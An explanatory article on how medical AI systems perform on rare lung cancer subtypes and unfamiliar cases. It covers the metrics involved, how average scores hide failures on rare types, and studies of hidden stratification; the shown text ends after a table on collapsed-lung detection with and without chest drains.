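# How medical AI performs on rare disease subtypes and on cases absent from its training data

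## Rare lung cancers, unfamiliar cases and how medical AI is scored

Medical AI systems take a scan, a microscope slide or a written case history and return a finding, a diagnosis or an estimate of risk. Developers train most of them on past cases, adjusting the model until its outputs match the answers that doctors gave. The model's ability to recognise a disease therefore depends on which cases it was trained on. A training set may hold thousands of examples of a common cancer, twenty of a rare one and none of another. Developers usually report one average score for the finished system, and that score depends mostly on common diseases.

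Lung cancer is useful for studying the problem because three types make up more than four fifths of cases, many rare types share much of the remainder, and doctors treat the types differently.

### Lung cancer types and why the type matters

Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, classify lung cancers by how the cells look under a microscope, with help from stains that mark particular proteins and, increasingly, from genetic tests. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, estimated that 2.48 million people developed lung cancer in 2022. According to IARC's *Global lung cancer incidence according to subtype* (2025), about half of them had adenocarcinoma, which usually starts in the outer lung. A quarter had squamous cell carcinoma, which usually starts near a central airway, and about a tenth had small cell carcinoma.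 Doctors call nearly all lung cancers other than small cell carcinoma "non-small cell lung cancer".

The first treatment decision depends on whether the cancer is small cell or non-small cell. Small cell carcinoma responds well to chemotherapy and surgeons generally do not operate on it, whereas surgery can cure a non-small cell tumour that is still removable. The US National Cancer Institute's summary for doctors, *Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Treatment (PDQ®)*, calls for an experienced lung pathologist to review the tissue before treatment starts, because the two types can look alike under the microscope.

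Treatment also depends on the type of non-small cell cancer. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* explains that patients with advanced adenocarcinoma need a test for mutations in the EGFR gene, because some drugs act on tumours with those mutations. In an early trial, 6 of 66 patients given bevacizumab, which blocks the growth of blood vessels, had life-threatening lung bleeding. The bleeding was more common in squamous tumours, and doctors now give the drug only to patients with other non-small cell types, according to *Evaluation of Anti-Angiogenic Therapy Combined with Immunotherapy and Chemotherapy*.

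The rare types have treatment rules of their own:

- **Large cell neuroendocrine carcinoma (LCNEC)** is a fast-growing tumour whose cells share features with hormone-producing cells. Surgeons remove it where they can, and oncologists commonly use the chemotherapy pair platinum-etoposide. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pulmonary Large-Cell Neuroendocrine Carcinoma*, cite less favourable results with platinum and pemetrexed and advise against substituting it merely because LCNEC resembles a non-small cell cancer.
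- **Carcinoids** are slow-growing neuroendocrine tumours, and surgery is the main treatment. Pathologists divide them into typical carcinoids and the more aggressive atypical ones. Typical carcinoids are eight to ten times as common, as Petrella, Cara and colleagues (2025) report in *Pulmonary Carcinoids*.
- **Adenosquamous carcinoma** contains both adenocarcinoma and squamous carcinoma, each making up at least a tenth of the tumour. Some of these tumours carry EGFR mutations, and *Safety and Efficacy of Aumolertinib as First‐Line Treatment* is a trial of an EGFR drug in such patients.
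- **Sarcomatoid carcinoma** looks partly like a sarcoma, a cancer of connective tissue. *Superior Vena Cava Syndrome and Pulmonary Embolism Revealing a Lung Sarcomatoid Carcinoma* gives a five-year survival of 17–29%.
- **NUT carcinoma** arises from a rearrangement of the gene NUTM1 and often affects people under 40 who have never smoked. Average survival is six to seven months. Drugs called BET inhibitors, which counter the effect of the rearranged gene, are in trials, as Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe in *Primary pulmonary NUT carcinoma*.

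| Type | Approximate share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma | 51% of lung cancers | IARC |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25% | IARC |
| Small cell carcinoma | 11% | IARC |
| Large cell carcinoma | 6.5% | IARC |
| Carcinoid | 1–2% | Petrella and colleagues |
| LCNEC | 0.58% in a US registry | Lee and colleagues |
| Adenosquamous carcinoma | 0.4–4% of non-small cell cancers | *Safety and Efficacy of Aumolertinib as First‐Line Treatment* |
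| Sarcomatoid carcinoma | 0.1–0.4% | *Superior Vena Cava Syndrome and Pulmonary Embolism Revealing a Lung Sarcomatoid Carcinoma* |
| NUT carcinoma | under 1% | Wu and colleagues |

The figures for rare types are rough. *Interventional Clinical Trials in Metastatic Pulmonary Large-Cell Neuroendocrine Carcinoma*, another review from 2026, gives 3% for LCNEC, about five times the registry figure. Part of the gap may be because LCNEC is hard to diagnose. Lee and colleagues point out that a small biopsy can miss it and that expert review sometimes changes an LCNEC diagnosis to another. Its classification has also changed. The NCI summary lists LCNEC as a variant of large cell carcinoma, while the 2021 WHO classification places it among the neuroendocrine tumours.

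Misdiagnoses reach AI systems through the training labels. Pathologists initially misdiagnose NUT carcinoma in 78% of cases, according to *Systematic review of PET imaging features and clinical applications*, so an archive of old slides probably includes some cases labelled with other diagnoses.

### The kinds of system

A scan detector searches a CT scan or an X-ray and marks suspicious spots, such as lung nodules. Related programs estimate how likely a nodule is to be cancer, or the patient's risk of lung cancer over the next few years. None of these tools identifies the type of tumour, and a scan often isn't enough to determine it, because a carcinoid can look like an adenocarcinoma or a squamous carcinoma on CT.

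A slide classifier identifies the tumour type from tissue. A laboratory scans the glass slide at high magnification, and software cuts the image into small tiles. A neural network scores each tile for each tumour type, and the software then combines the scores into one answer for the slide. In *Deep Learning Facilitates Distinguishing Histologic Subtypes of Pulmonary Neuroendocrine Tumors*, Ilié, Benzaquen and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to distinguish small cell carcinoma, LCNEC and atypical carcinoid, using 18,752 tiles from 60 slides, 20 of each type. It reached 98% accuracy on a separate test set, though all the slides came from one hospital in Nice.

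Foundation models are an attempt to get round the shortage of labelled slides, since twenty is a small number from which to learn what a tumour looks like. Developers first train a large model on many slides without diagnostic labels, and it learns to convert any tile into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its visual content. They then train a small classifier on those features using whatever labelled slides they have. In *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, Bertolaccini, Chiari and colleagues (2026) report that the foundation model Prov-GigaPath was trained on 1.3 billion tiles from 171,189 slides. They see the appeal of foundation models for rare diseases but warn that a model that appears to generalise may still perform poorly on tumour types that had few examples in its training collection.

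Language models take text, such as a description of symptoms and test results, and answer in text. Vision-language models also accept images. Both can write the name of any disease, whereas a slide classifier chooses from a list its developers fixed in advance.

### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and AUC

Suppose a hospital network runs a slide classifier on 10,000 patients with lung cancer, 3% of whom have LCNEC, to find those who have it. The counts below are invented.

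| | Has LCNEC | Has another lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the slide | 240 | 485 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 60 | 9,215 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that the system flags, here 240 of 300, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that it leaves unflagged, here 9,215 of 9,700, or 95%. The disease in this example is LCNEC, and the patients without it have other cancers. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, here 240 of 725, or 33%. About two in three flags are therefore false alarms, despite the 95% specificity.

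AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a system that answers only yes or no, the AUC can be calculated from the table. If each of the 300 LCNEC slides is paired with each of the 9,700 others, the classifier flags only the LCNEC slide in 76% of pairs, only the other slide in 1%, and both or neither in 23%. The AUC is therefore 0.76 plus half of 0.23, or 0.875.

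Most classifiers produce a graded score, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which a slide is flagged. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it is convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to performance at the threshold in use. Bertolaccini and colleagues argue that, for programs that assess nodules, the choice of threshold matters more than a small difference in AUC.

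Researchers evaluate scan detectors by false alarms per scan rather than specificity, because a scan has no fixed number of healthy spots from which to calculate specificity. Bertolaccini and colleagues cite a comparison on 102 routine CT scans containing 353 nodules or masses. Radiologists found 90–94% of them with 1.6 to 3.6 false alarms per scan, while two commercial systems found 80–89% with 5.3 to 8.0.

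### How a case can be unfamiliar

Large cell neuroendocrine carcinoma (LCNEC) is a rare lung cancer that can be present in a classifier's training data. When it is, the classifier has the correct label but few examples to learn it from, so the obvious remedy is to train on more LCNEC slides.

A familiar disease can also look unusual. Small cell carcinoma is common enough that a training set can include many cases, but a biopsy needle often crushes the cells and leaves a smeared fragment with little visible structure. Ilié and colleagues say that crushed biopsies and loose-cell samples make up about 70% of diagnostic specimens for lung neuroendocrine tumours, yet they trained and tested their classifier on well-preserved surgical tissue, which they list as a limitation. The model would need biopsies in its training data, because more surgical slides would not help much.

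The hardest case is a disease for which the model has no label. The 2021 WHO classification introduced a category for thoracic SMARCA4-deficient undifferentiated tumour, an aggressive cancer that has lost the SMARCA4 protein. A classifier whose labels come from an earlier edition cannot output this diagnosis, though its training set may contain images of the tumour under another label. The first stains on a biopsy typically separate only adenocarcinoma from squamous carcinoma, and *Thoracic SMARCA4-deficient undifferentiated tumor prone to misdiagnosis as lung adenocarcinoma* warns that the tumour can be mistaken for adenocarcinoma. If a model performs differently on such an unlabelled subgroup within a larger class, this is called hidden stratification.

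Researchers call a case unlike those in the training data out-of-distribution, or OOD. No natural boundary separates OOD cases from the rest, so each study sets its own. Many studies also divide OOD cases into near-OOD, which are hard to distinguish from the training data, and far-OOD, which are easy to distinguish.

### Covariate, prevalence and semantic shift

The same difficulty arises for whole patient populations. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

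In a covariate shift, the inputs differ from the training data while the diseases and their labels stay the same. For example, one hospital may use thicker CT slices than another, stain its slides a deeper pink, or see older patients. A model that relies on the appearance of one laboratory's slides may misclassify tumours on another's, even if it would have classified them correctly on slides from the original laboratory.

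A prevalence shift is a change in how common each disease is. Among men, IARC found the highest rates of adenocarcinoma in East Asia and the highest rates of squamous and small cell carcinoma in eastern Europe, so a system moved between those regions would be used on a different mix of tumours. If the invented classifier above keeps its 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but LCNEC makes up 0.58% of cases (the registry figure) instead of 3%, it flags about 46 patients with LCNEC and 497 without it in every 10,000. Its positive predictive value drops from 33% to under 9%, while its AUC remains 0.875.

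A semantic shift occurs when a model is used on a disease or class that had no label in training, such as a SMARCA4-deficient tumour given to a classifier built on older categories. Several shifts can occur at once, as when a specialist cancer centre adopts a model from a general hospital but has different scanners, more rare tumours and some tumour types that the model's developers never listed.

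### Why a classifier with fixed labels must choose one of them

Take a classifier with three labels: small cell carcinoma, LCNEC and atypical carcinoid. For each slide the network first calculates a raw score for each label, which can be any number, positive or negative. A standard final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three:

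p(label) = e^score(label) ÷ (e^score(small cell) + e^score(LCNEC) + e^score(atypical carcinoid))

The three probabilities always add up to one, so none is left for any other disease. If the slide shows a NUT carcinoma and the raw scores are 2, 0.5 and −1, softmax returns 78.6% small cell carcinoma, 17.5% LCNEC and 3.9% atypical carcinoid. The system then reports a probable small cell carcinoma, a misdiagnosis that pathologists also make with NUT carcinoma. A doctor who accepts the answer has no reason to order the NUT stain that would correct it.

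The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so subtracting 5 from each, to get −3, −4.5 and −6, doesn't change them. A slide that fits all three labels poorly can therefore produce the same 78.6% as a slide that fits one of them well. The percentage compares the known labels with one another, on the assumption that one of them is right.

Developers can let a classifier withhold a diagnosis. Ilié and colleagues accepted a diagnosis from theirs only if it assigned at least half of the tumour area to one type, and it gave none of its three diagnoses to the 25 adenocarcinomas included as a check. The rule did not help with four tumours that combined small cell carcinoma and LCNEC. The classifier had no label for a mixture, so it labelled two as small cell carcinoma and two as LCNEC, with between 54% and 66% of the tumour area assigned to the chosen type. It also had no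 label for typical carcinoid, the more common form of carcinoid, and the test set contained none, so the 98% accuracy does not show how it would classify one.

Other systems score each disease separately, so an unknown tumour can score low on all of them. The system may then report no finding, which a hurried reader could mistake for a normal result. Some systems add an "other" label, which works to the extent that its training examples resemble the tumours that turn up later. Language models have no fixed list of diagnoses unless the user supplies one, so they can answer "NUT carcinoma", but they may not do so when the case looks like something more common.

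## Why a high average can hide failure on a rare type

In an invented example, a hospital network tests a scan detector on 1,000 patients known to have lung cancer, 970 with common types and 30 with a rare one. The detector finds about 931 of the common cancers (96%) and 12 of the rare ones (40%). Its overall sensitivity is 94.3%, although it misses 18 of the 30 rare cancers.

### Sensitivity and AUC as weighted averages

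Overall sensitivity is the average of the sensitivities for each type, weighted by each type's share of the cancers tested:

overall sensitivity = (share of type 1 × sensitivity for type 1) + (share of type 2 × sensitivity for type 2) + …

In the example, overall sensitivity is 0.97 × 96% + 0.03 × 40% = 94.3%. A type's share of cases limits how much it can change overall sensitivity. If the detector missed all 30 rare cancers, overall sensitivity would be 93.1%, and if it found all 30, it would be 96.1%, a difference of three percentage points. For LCNEC, at the registry share of 0.58%, the difference would be about 0.6 points.

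The same rule holds for any score that counts each patient once, including a slide classifier's accuracy. Some developers also average over types instead of patients, which here gives (96% + 40%) ÷ 2 = 68%. That average shows the failure, but half of its weight comes from only 30 patients.

AUC follows the rule too, as long as the analyst compares every cancer type with the same cancer-free patients. The randomly chosen cancer in each comparison is a common one 97% of the time and a rare one 3% of the time, so:

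overall AUC = 0.97 × AUC for common types + 0.03 × AUC for the rare type

With an AUC of 0.97 for the common types and a poor 0.70 for the rare one, the overall AUC is 0.962.

The rule fails if the analyst also splits the negatives into groups, for instance by hospital. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) explains that AUC depends on pairs of cases, so the AUCs of separate subsets do not simply add up. For two groups, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives a formula with four terms, two for pairs within a group and two for pairs across groups.

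Pairs that match a cancer patient from one group with a cancer-free patient from another can greatly affect the overall AUC. For example, a detector might rank patients perfectly within each of two hospitals, while a scanner setting pushes every score at the second hospital above every score at the first. If each hospital supplies half the cancers and half the cancer-free patients, a quarter of all pairs match a cancer from the first hospital with a cancer-free patient from the second, and the detector ranks all of these wrongly. The AUC is then 1 at each hospital but 0.75 for the two together.

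### How many rare cases a test needs

Reporting sensitivity by type can reveal the failure, but the estimate for a rare type is often too uncertain to use. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for overall sensitivity extends about 1.5 points either side of 94.3%. For the rare type, with 12 of 30 cancers found, the interval runs from about 23% to 59%.

A perfect result leaves uncertainty as well. If a detector's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)^n. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

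upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for side effects that no patient in a small trial has had. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the bound is about 3/*n* once *n* is above 30 or so. With no misses in 30 cases, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%. A test set of 1,000 lung cancers would contain about six LCNECs at the registry share, and a detector that found all six could still have a miss rate of 39%. (At such a small number the shortcut is too rough, since 3/6 gives 50%.)

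According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use the 3/*n* rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, including within age and sex subgroups, but the rule can suggest that such a side effect is more common than it is. For a detector, the bound is an upper limit on the miss rate, so one that found all six LCNECs may well be excellent.

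To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 cases with no misses. Allowing for a miss or two requires more cases:

| Cases tested | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 5% | Chance of passing if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 55% |

Hallee and Metzroth (2017) list the same three sample sizes for computer simulations in the nuclear industry, where engineers want 95% confidence about the 95th percentile of a result.

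The last column shows that a good detector with a 2% miss rate would fail the smallest test 70% of the time. The tester also has to choose the sample size in advance. If the tester instead starts with 59 cases and extends the test to 93 after one miss and to 124 after a second, a detector with a 5% miss rate has about a 9% chance of passing.

If a type makes up 1% of lung cancers and screening finds cancer in 1% of people, one person in 10,000 screened has that type, so collecting 59 cases would take about 590,000 screens. For LCNEC, based on its share of lung cancers in registry data, it would take about a million. Researchers can use known cases from hospital archives instead, but those may differ from the cases that screening finds.

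Statisticians can also improve estimates from a small sample by using data from other groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a method that gave more accurate estimates than analysing each group separately, even for groups of fewer than 25 people. It was designed for groups that combine several attributes, such as age and sex, so a small group shares attributes with larger ones. A tumour like NUT carcinoma may have no similar tumour type to draw data from, and an estimate based on other lung cancers could overstate performance on it.

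### Apparent failures that are due to chance

Small subgroups can also make a reliable detector look faulty. A detector that finds 96% of cancers of every type has about a 6% chance of missing two or more of ten cases of any one type. If it is tested on ten cases of each of 20 types, there is a 70% chance that its measured sensitivity will be 80% or lower for at least one type. A researcher who reported only the worst type would be reporting random variation.

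*Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes a trial of some 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks, in which 804 of those given aspirin died of vascular causes within a month, against 1,016 of those given a placebo. When the investigators divided the patients by astrological sign, aspirin appeared useless for those born under Libra or Gemini, with 150 deaths against 147, but appeared to halve mortality among Capricorns. Peto adds that subgroup analyses are also insensitive, so a researcher can find false differences and miss real ones in the same data.

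Sampling noise also makes summaries of the gaps between groups exaggerate them. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that the variance measured between groups equals, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance within groups. In one of their simulations, a model had exactly 80% accuracy on each of 100 groups of 50 people, yet sampling noise alone would spread the measured accuracies with a standard deviation of almost six percentage points. Lum and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts this noise. When they applied it to a model that predicts income, what had looked like clear differences in sensitivity by race and age were no longer distinguishable from zero.

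A common safeguard is to list the subgroups before seeing the results and to require stronger evidence when there are many of them. The software toolbox *meval* (2025) limits the number of tests by comparing each subgroup only with patients who differ from it on every attribute that defines it. Young women, for example, are compared with patients who are neither young nor women. The toolbox then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With 20 subgroups, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0025 (0.05 ÷ 20) to count as significant.

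Stricter thresholds make real failures harder to detect, and rare types have few cases. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using 50,650 admissions and 158 subgroups chosen in advance. The gap in AUC between the models was distinguishable from a preset minimum in nine subgroups. Only one of the nine, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough to support the finding adequately.

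A subgroup test that finds no problem may therefore mean only that the group was too small. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, ran an audit procedure on synthetic patient records, so they knew the true source of each gap. Statistical significance depended less on a gap's absolute size than on how it compared with the smallest gap the sample could detect. For sensitivity, the relevant sample size is the number of patients with the disease in the smaller group, because cancer-free patients provide no information about whether a detector finds LCNEC.

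A real gap in performance between subtypes can come from differences in the data rather than a fault in the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even the best possible model will usually perform differently on groups whose data differ. If one tumour type reaches the laboratory mainly as crushed biopsies and another mainly as surgical specimens, a classifier will probably do worse on the first. Comparing the two types on biopsies alone would show how much of the gap is due to the specimens.

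### What training on average error favours

The average also shapes the model during training. Developers usually adjust a model to minimise its average loss, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong each answer is:

average loss = (loss on case 1 + loss on case 2 + … + loss on case *n*) ÷ *n*

A type that makes up 3% of the training cases has 3% of the weight in the average. If training raised sensitivity on that type from 40% to 96%, the overall miss rate would fall by 1.7 percentage points. Raising sensitivity on the common types from 96% to 97.7% would lower it by the same amount.

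*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) contains a short proof that minimizing average error can conflict with minimizing error on a rare type. If a model has the lowest average error of all those a developer could choose, any other model with different error rates by type must do worse on at least one type. Otherwise, it would do better on some types and no worse on the rest, so its average would be lower than the lowest possible. The proof applies to a fixed set of possible models and to the exact minimum. A larger model or better data may improve every type at once, and ordinary training may stop short of the minimum.

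Minimising average error can require a model to learn from rare cases. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) analyses data with a few common subgroups and many rare ones, where a model often cannot label a subgroup correctly until it has seen an example of it. If a training set has *n* cases and a subgroup makes up about one in *n* of the population, learning it from its single example lowers the average error by roughly 1/*n*. If the subgroup is much rarer, the benefit is negligible. One example is not enough to tell these situations apart, so the best strategy for minimising average error is to learn from the example either way.

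Rare subgroups can together add a lot to a model's overall error. In Feldman's numerical example, with 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples were the only one of their kind, and a model that failed to fit them would have an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable. The analysis gives much less reason to expect that an accurate model will do well on any single rare type. According to *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020), which uses a similar model, a learner could ignore the very rarest subgroups with almost no increase in expected error, if it could identify them.

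Developers can train for something other than the average:

- **Balancing the data.** They can discard common cases until the groups are equal in size. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that this can lower the error on the worst group when the data have long tails, and that it makes no difference for some distributions without them.
- **Concentrating on the hardest cases.** *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a method that minimises the average loss on whichever fraction of the training cases currently has the highest loss. The developer does not need to know the subtypes. In an archive with misdiagnosed slides, however, some of the hardest cases will be hard because their labels are wrong.
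- **Setting a limit for every group.** *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) sets a maximum error for any group and then finds the lowest overall error within that limit. Tightening the limit can raise the overall error, so the developer can see what protection for the worst group costs. This method needs subtype labels.

### Models with the same average

Two models with the same average can perform differently on a rare type. A detector with 94.7% sensitivity on common cancers and 80% on the rare type has an overall sensitivity of 94.3%, the same as the detector with 96% on common cancers and 40% on the rare type. A developer who compares only overall sensitivity has no basis for preferring the first.

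D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on ordinary test data. Which model it produces depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, and the models may behave differently on other data.

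D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random start of the final training stage. The copies' AUCs varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, by more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). The team repeated the experiment with ten copies of a skin-condition classifier, whose accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. The variation was probably more than noise for one of these skin types (p = 0.03) but could be noise for another. The team describes the skin results as exploratory.

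Models that perform about equally well overall can disagree about individual patients. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical image classifiers in sets of 50 that differed only in their random start. In the main experiments, which covered 1,000 of the classifiers, statistical tests could distinguish only two from the best model in their set. Yet the share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell classifiers to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound classifiers.

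A hospital could run several models and send the cases they disagree on to a doctor. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this improved accuracy on the remaining cases. However, they also found images that every model in a set got wrong in the same way, and disagreement cannot catch those. A rare tumour that closely resembles a common one could plausibly be such a case. Neither study tested rare cancer types, so the evidence that random starts matter for them is indirect.

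### Total errors and total harm

There is a good argument for choosing a model by its average sensitivity. If the test set has the same mix of cancers as the hospital's patients, and every missed cancer is equally harmful, the model with the highest average is expected to do the least harm through missed cancers. A test also measures the average more precisely than any other figure.

The argument depends on every miss being equally harmful. Call the original detector model A, and compare it with a model B that finds 94% of common cancers and 80% of rare ones. Per 1,000 cancers, A misses about 39 common and 18 rare, or 57 in all. B misses about 58 common and 6 rare, or 64. On the average, A is better, at 94.3% against 93.6%. Now count each missed rare cancer as two or three times as harmful as a missed common one:

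| Harm of a missed rare cancer, relative to a common one | Model A, total harm | Model B, total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 64 |
| 2 | 75 | 70 |
| 3 | 93 | 76 |

The ranking changes once a missed rare cancer is more than about 1.6 times as harmful.

False alarms do harm too, and decision curve analysis is a standard way to include them. It starts from the risk at which a patient would accept further investigation. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that a missed cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. The method then calculates:

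net benefit = (true positives ÷ *n*) − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *p* is the threshold risk. The result can differ from a ranking by AUC. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models of prostate cancer risk with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the higher AUC gave somewhat inaccurate probabilities. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it could not show whether that inaccuracy would lead to worse decisions.

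Suppose model B also causes 40 more unnecessary biopsies than A for every 1,000 cancers. At the 20% threshold, those biopsies are as harmful as missing ten common cancers. B would then be the better choice only if missing a rare cancer were more than about 2.5 times as harmful as missing a common one.

Standard net benefit still counts every detected cancer equally. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula with a single overall sensitivity, which is the same weighted average as before. To account for type, an analyst has to split that term by type and give each type its own weight.

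Rarity alone does not justify giving a cancer type more weight in the average. A short delay in diagnosis may do less harm with a slow-growing carcinoid than with small cell carcinoma, but never finding the carcinoid could deprive the patient of a cure. The benefit of detecting NUT carcinoma earlier depends on whether the drugs now in trials work. Doctors and patients could reasonably choose different weights, but they can apply them only if the developer reports results for each type.

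## Test sets relabelled by subtype

Few researchers report results for each type of tumour. Yao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the fairness of AI prediction models by Quasi-Pareto improvement*, counted 48 papers from the previous five years on AI systems that distinguish benign from malignant thyroid nodules. Forty-four gave results only for all patients together or for papillary carcinoma, which makes up 85–95% of thyroid cancers, and the other four discussed the rarer types. Yao and colleagues see the same neglect in lung cancer research, where a typical study sorts slides only into adenocarcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and normal tissue.

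They then tested a model on their own thyroid ultrasound images, in which papillary carcinoma made up 95.9% of the cancers, follicular carcinoma 3.3% and medullary carcinoma 0.8%. The model's AUC for papillary carcinoma was more than 46% higher than for follicular carcinoma and more than 30% higher than for medullary carcinoma. When they added papillary cases to the training set and kept the number of rare cases fixed, performance on the rare types first improved and then fell.

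Testers often cannot calculate such figures because the test set has no subtype labels. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets* (2022), a guide for developers of pathology AI, notes that hidden stratification can be detected only if the test set includes information that identifies each subgroup. Researchers who want to study the problem in an existing test set therefore have to add the labels themselves.

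### Three ways to look for hidden subgroups

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) relabelled several collections of X-rays by subtype. In one of their examples, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, and tumours both near the central airways and at the edge of the lung. The team compared three ways of finding such subgroups.

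One way to measure performance on subtypes is to list them in advance and have experts label every test case, a method called schema completion. It gives a sensitivity for each listed subtype, but it takes a lot of expert time and misses any subtype left off the list. For example, a pathologist who listed lung tumours before the 2021 WHO classification might well have left out the SMARCA4-deficient tumour.

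In error auditing, which is also one step of the medical algorithmic audit, an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. The expert needs no list of subgroups and labels only those that look suspicious, but can easily overlook a rare subtype. If a detector misses three of the six large-cell neuroendocrine carcinomas in a test set of 1,000 lung cancers, the expert has to notice those three among perhaps 50 other misses.

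The third approach uses software to cluster cases within each class that the model represents similarly, and then compares the clusters' error rates. An expert still has to examine any cluster with a high error rate and work out what its cases have in common.

### Rarity, wrong labels and faint signs

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues first tried schema completion on ordinary photographs, where they could control the causes of failure. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad classes, each divided into five narrower classes of equal size. The team trained a classifier on the broad labels and measured its accuracy on the narrower classes. For some narrower classes, accuracy was more than 30 percentage points lower than for the broad class as a whole. When the team shuffled the narrower labels at random, the variance in accuracy between the narrower classes fell by 66% on average, so chance could account for only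 about a third of the original variance.

The team then removed three quarters of the dolphin photographs from the training set. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Wrong labels had a similar effect. With a quarter of the mountain photographs mislabelled, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the broad class fell from 87% to 82%. Archives of rare tumours such as NUT carcinoma may have both few examples and wrong labels.

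The medical test used a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist on the team labelled 643 fractures by location and by how far the broken bone had moved, with a separate group for subtle fractures.

| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subtrochanteric (in the upper shaft of the thigh bone) | 29 | 95.7% |
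| Severely displaced | 228 | 99.6% |

The model's sensitivity was significantly lower for subtle fractures and for cervical fractures than overall (p < 0.01). The size of the gap for subtle fractures is uncertain, because there were only 38 of them and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 75% to 97%. Subtle fractures were also so few that finding 98% of them would have raised overall sensitivity by only half a percentage point.

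The subgroup AUCs did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so a developer who compared only AUCs would have found no evidence of a problem. However, the model missed about one in ten subtle fractures at the threshold in use.

Rarity alone doesn't explain these results. Subtrochanteric fractures were rarer than cervical ones, yet the model found a larger share of them, though 29 cases are too few to confirm the difference. The radiologist classified each fracture by both location and appearance, so the groups overlap, and some cervical fractures may also have been subtle. A mammography study, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, adjusted for this kind of overlap statistically. Architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, raised the risk that a model would miss an abnormality even after the researchers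 allowed for breast density, race and age.

In a third collection, MURA, the most common of three labelled subgroups had the worst results. MURA contains X-rays of limbs that radiologists had marked "normal" or "abnormal" during routine work. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a model on these labels. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants (11% of the abnormal cases) and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease (43%). Metal is easy to see on an X-ray, whereas joint wear can be faint. The original labels were also poor for joint disease, with only 60% of those cases marked abnormal. The team suspects that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, and doubts that this failure would harm patients.

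### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The study's best-known result concerns collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, in which air gathers between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

A radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing model trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs the model had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every case of collapsed lung in the test set by whether the patient had a drain.

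| Collapsed lungs | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

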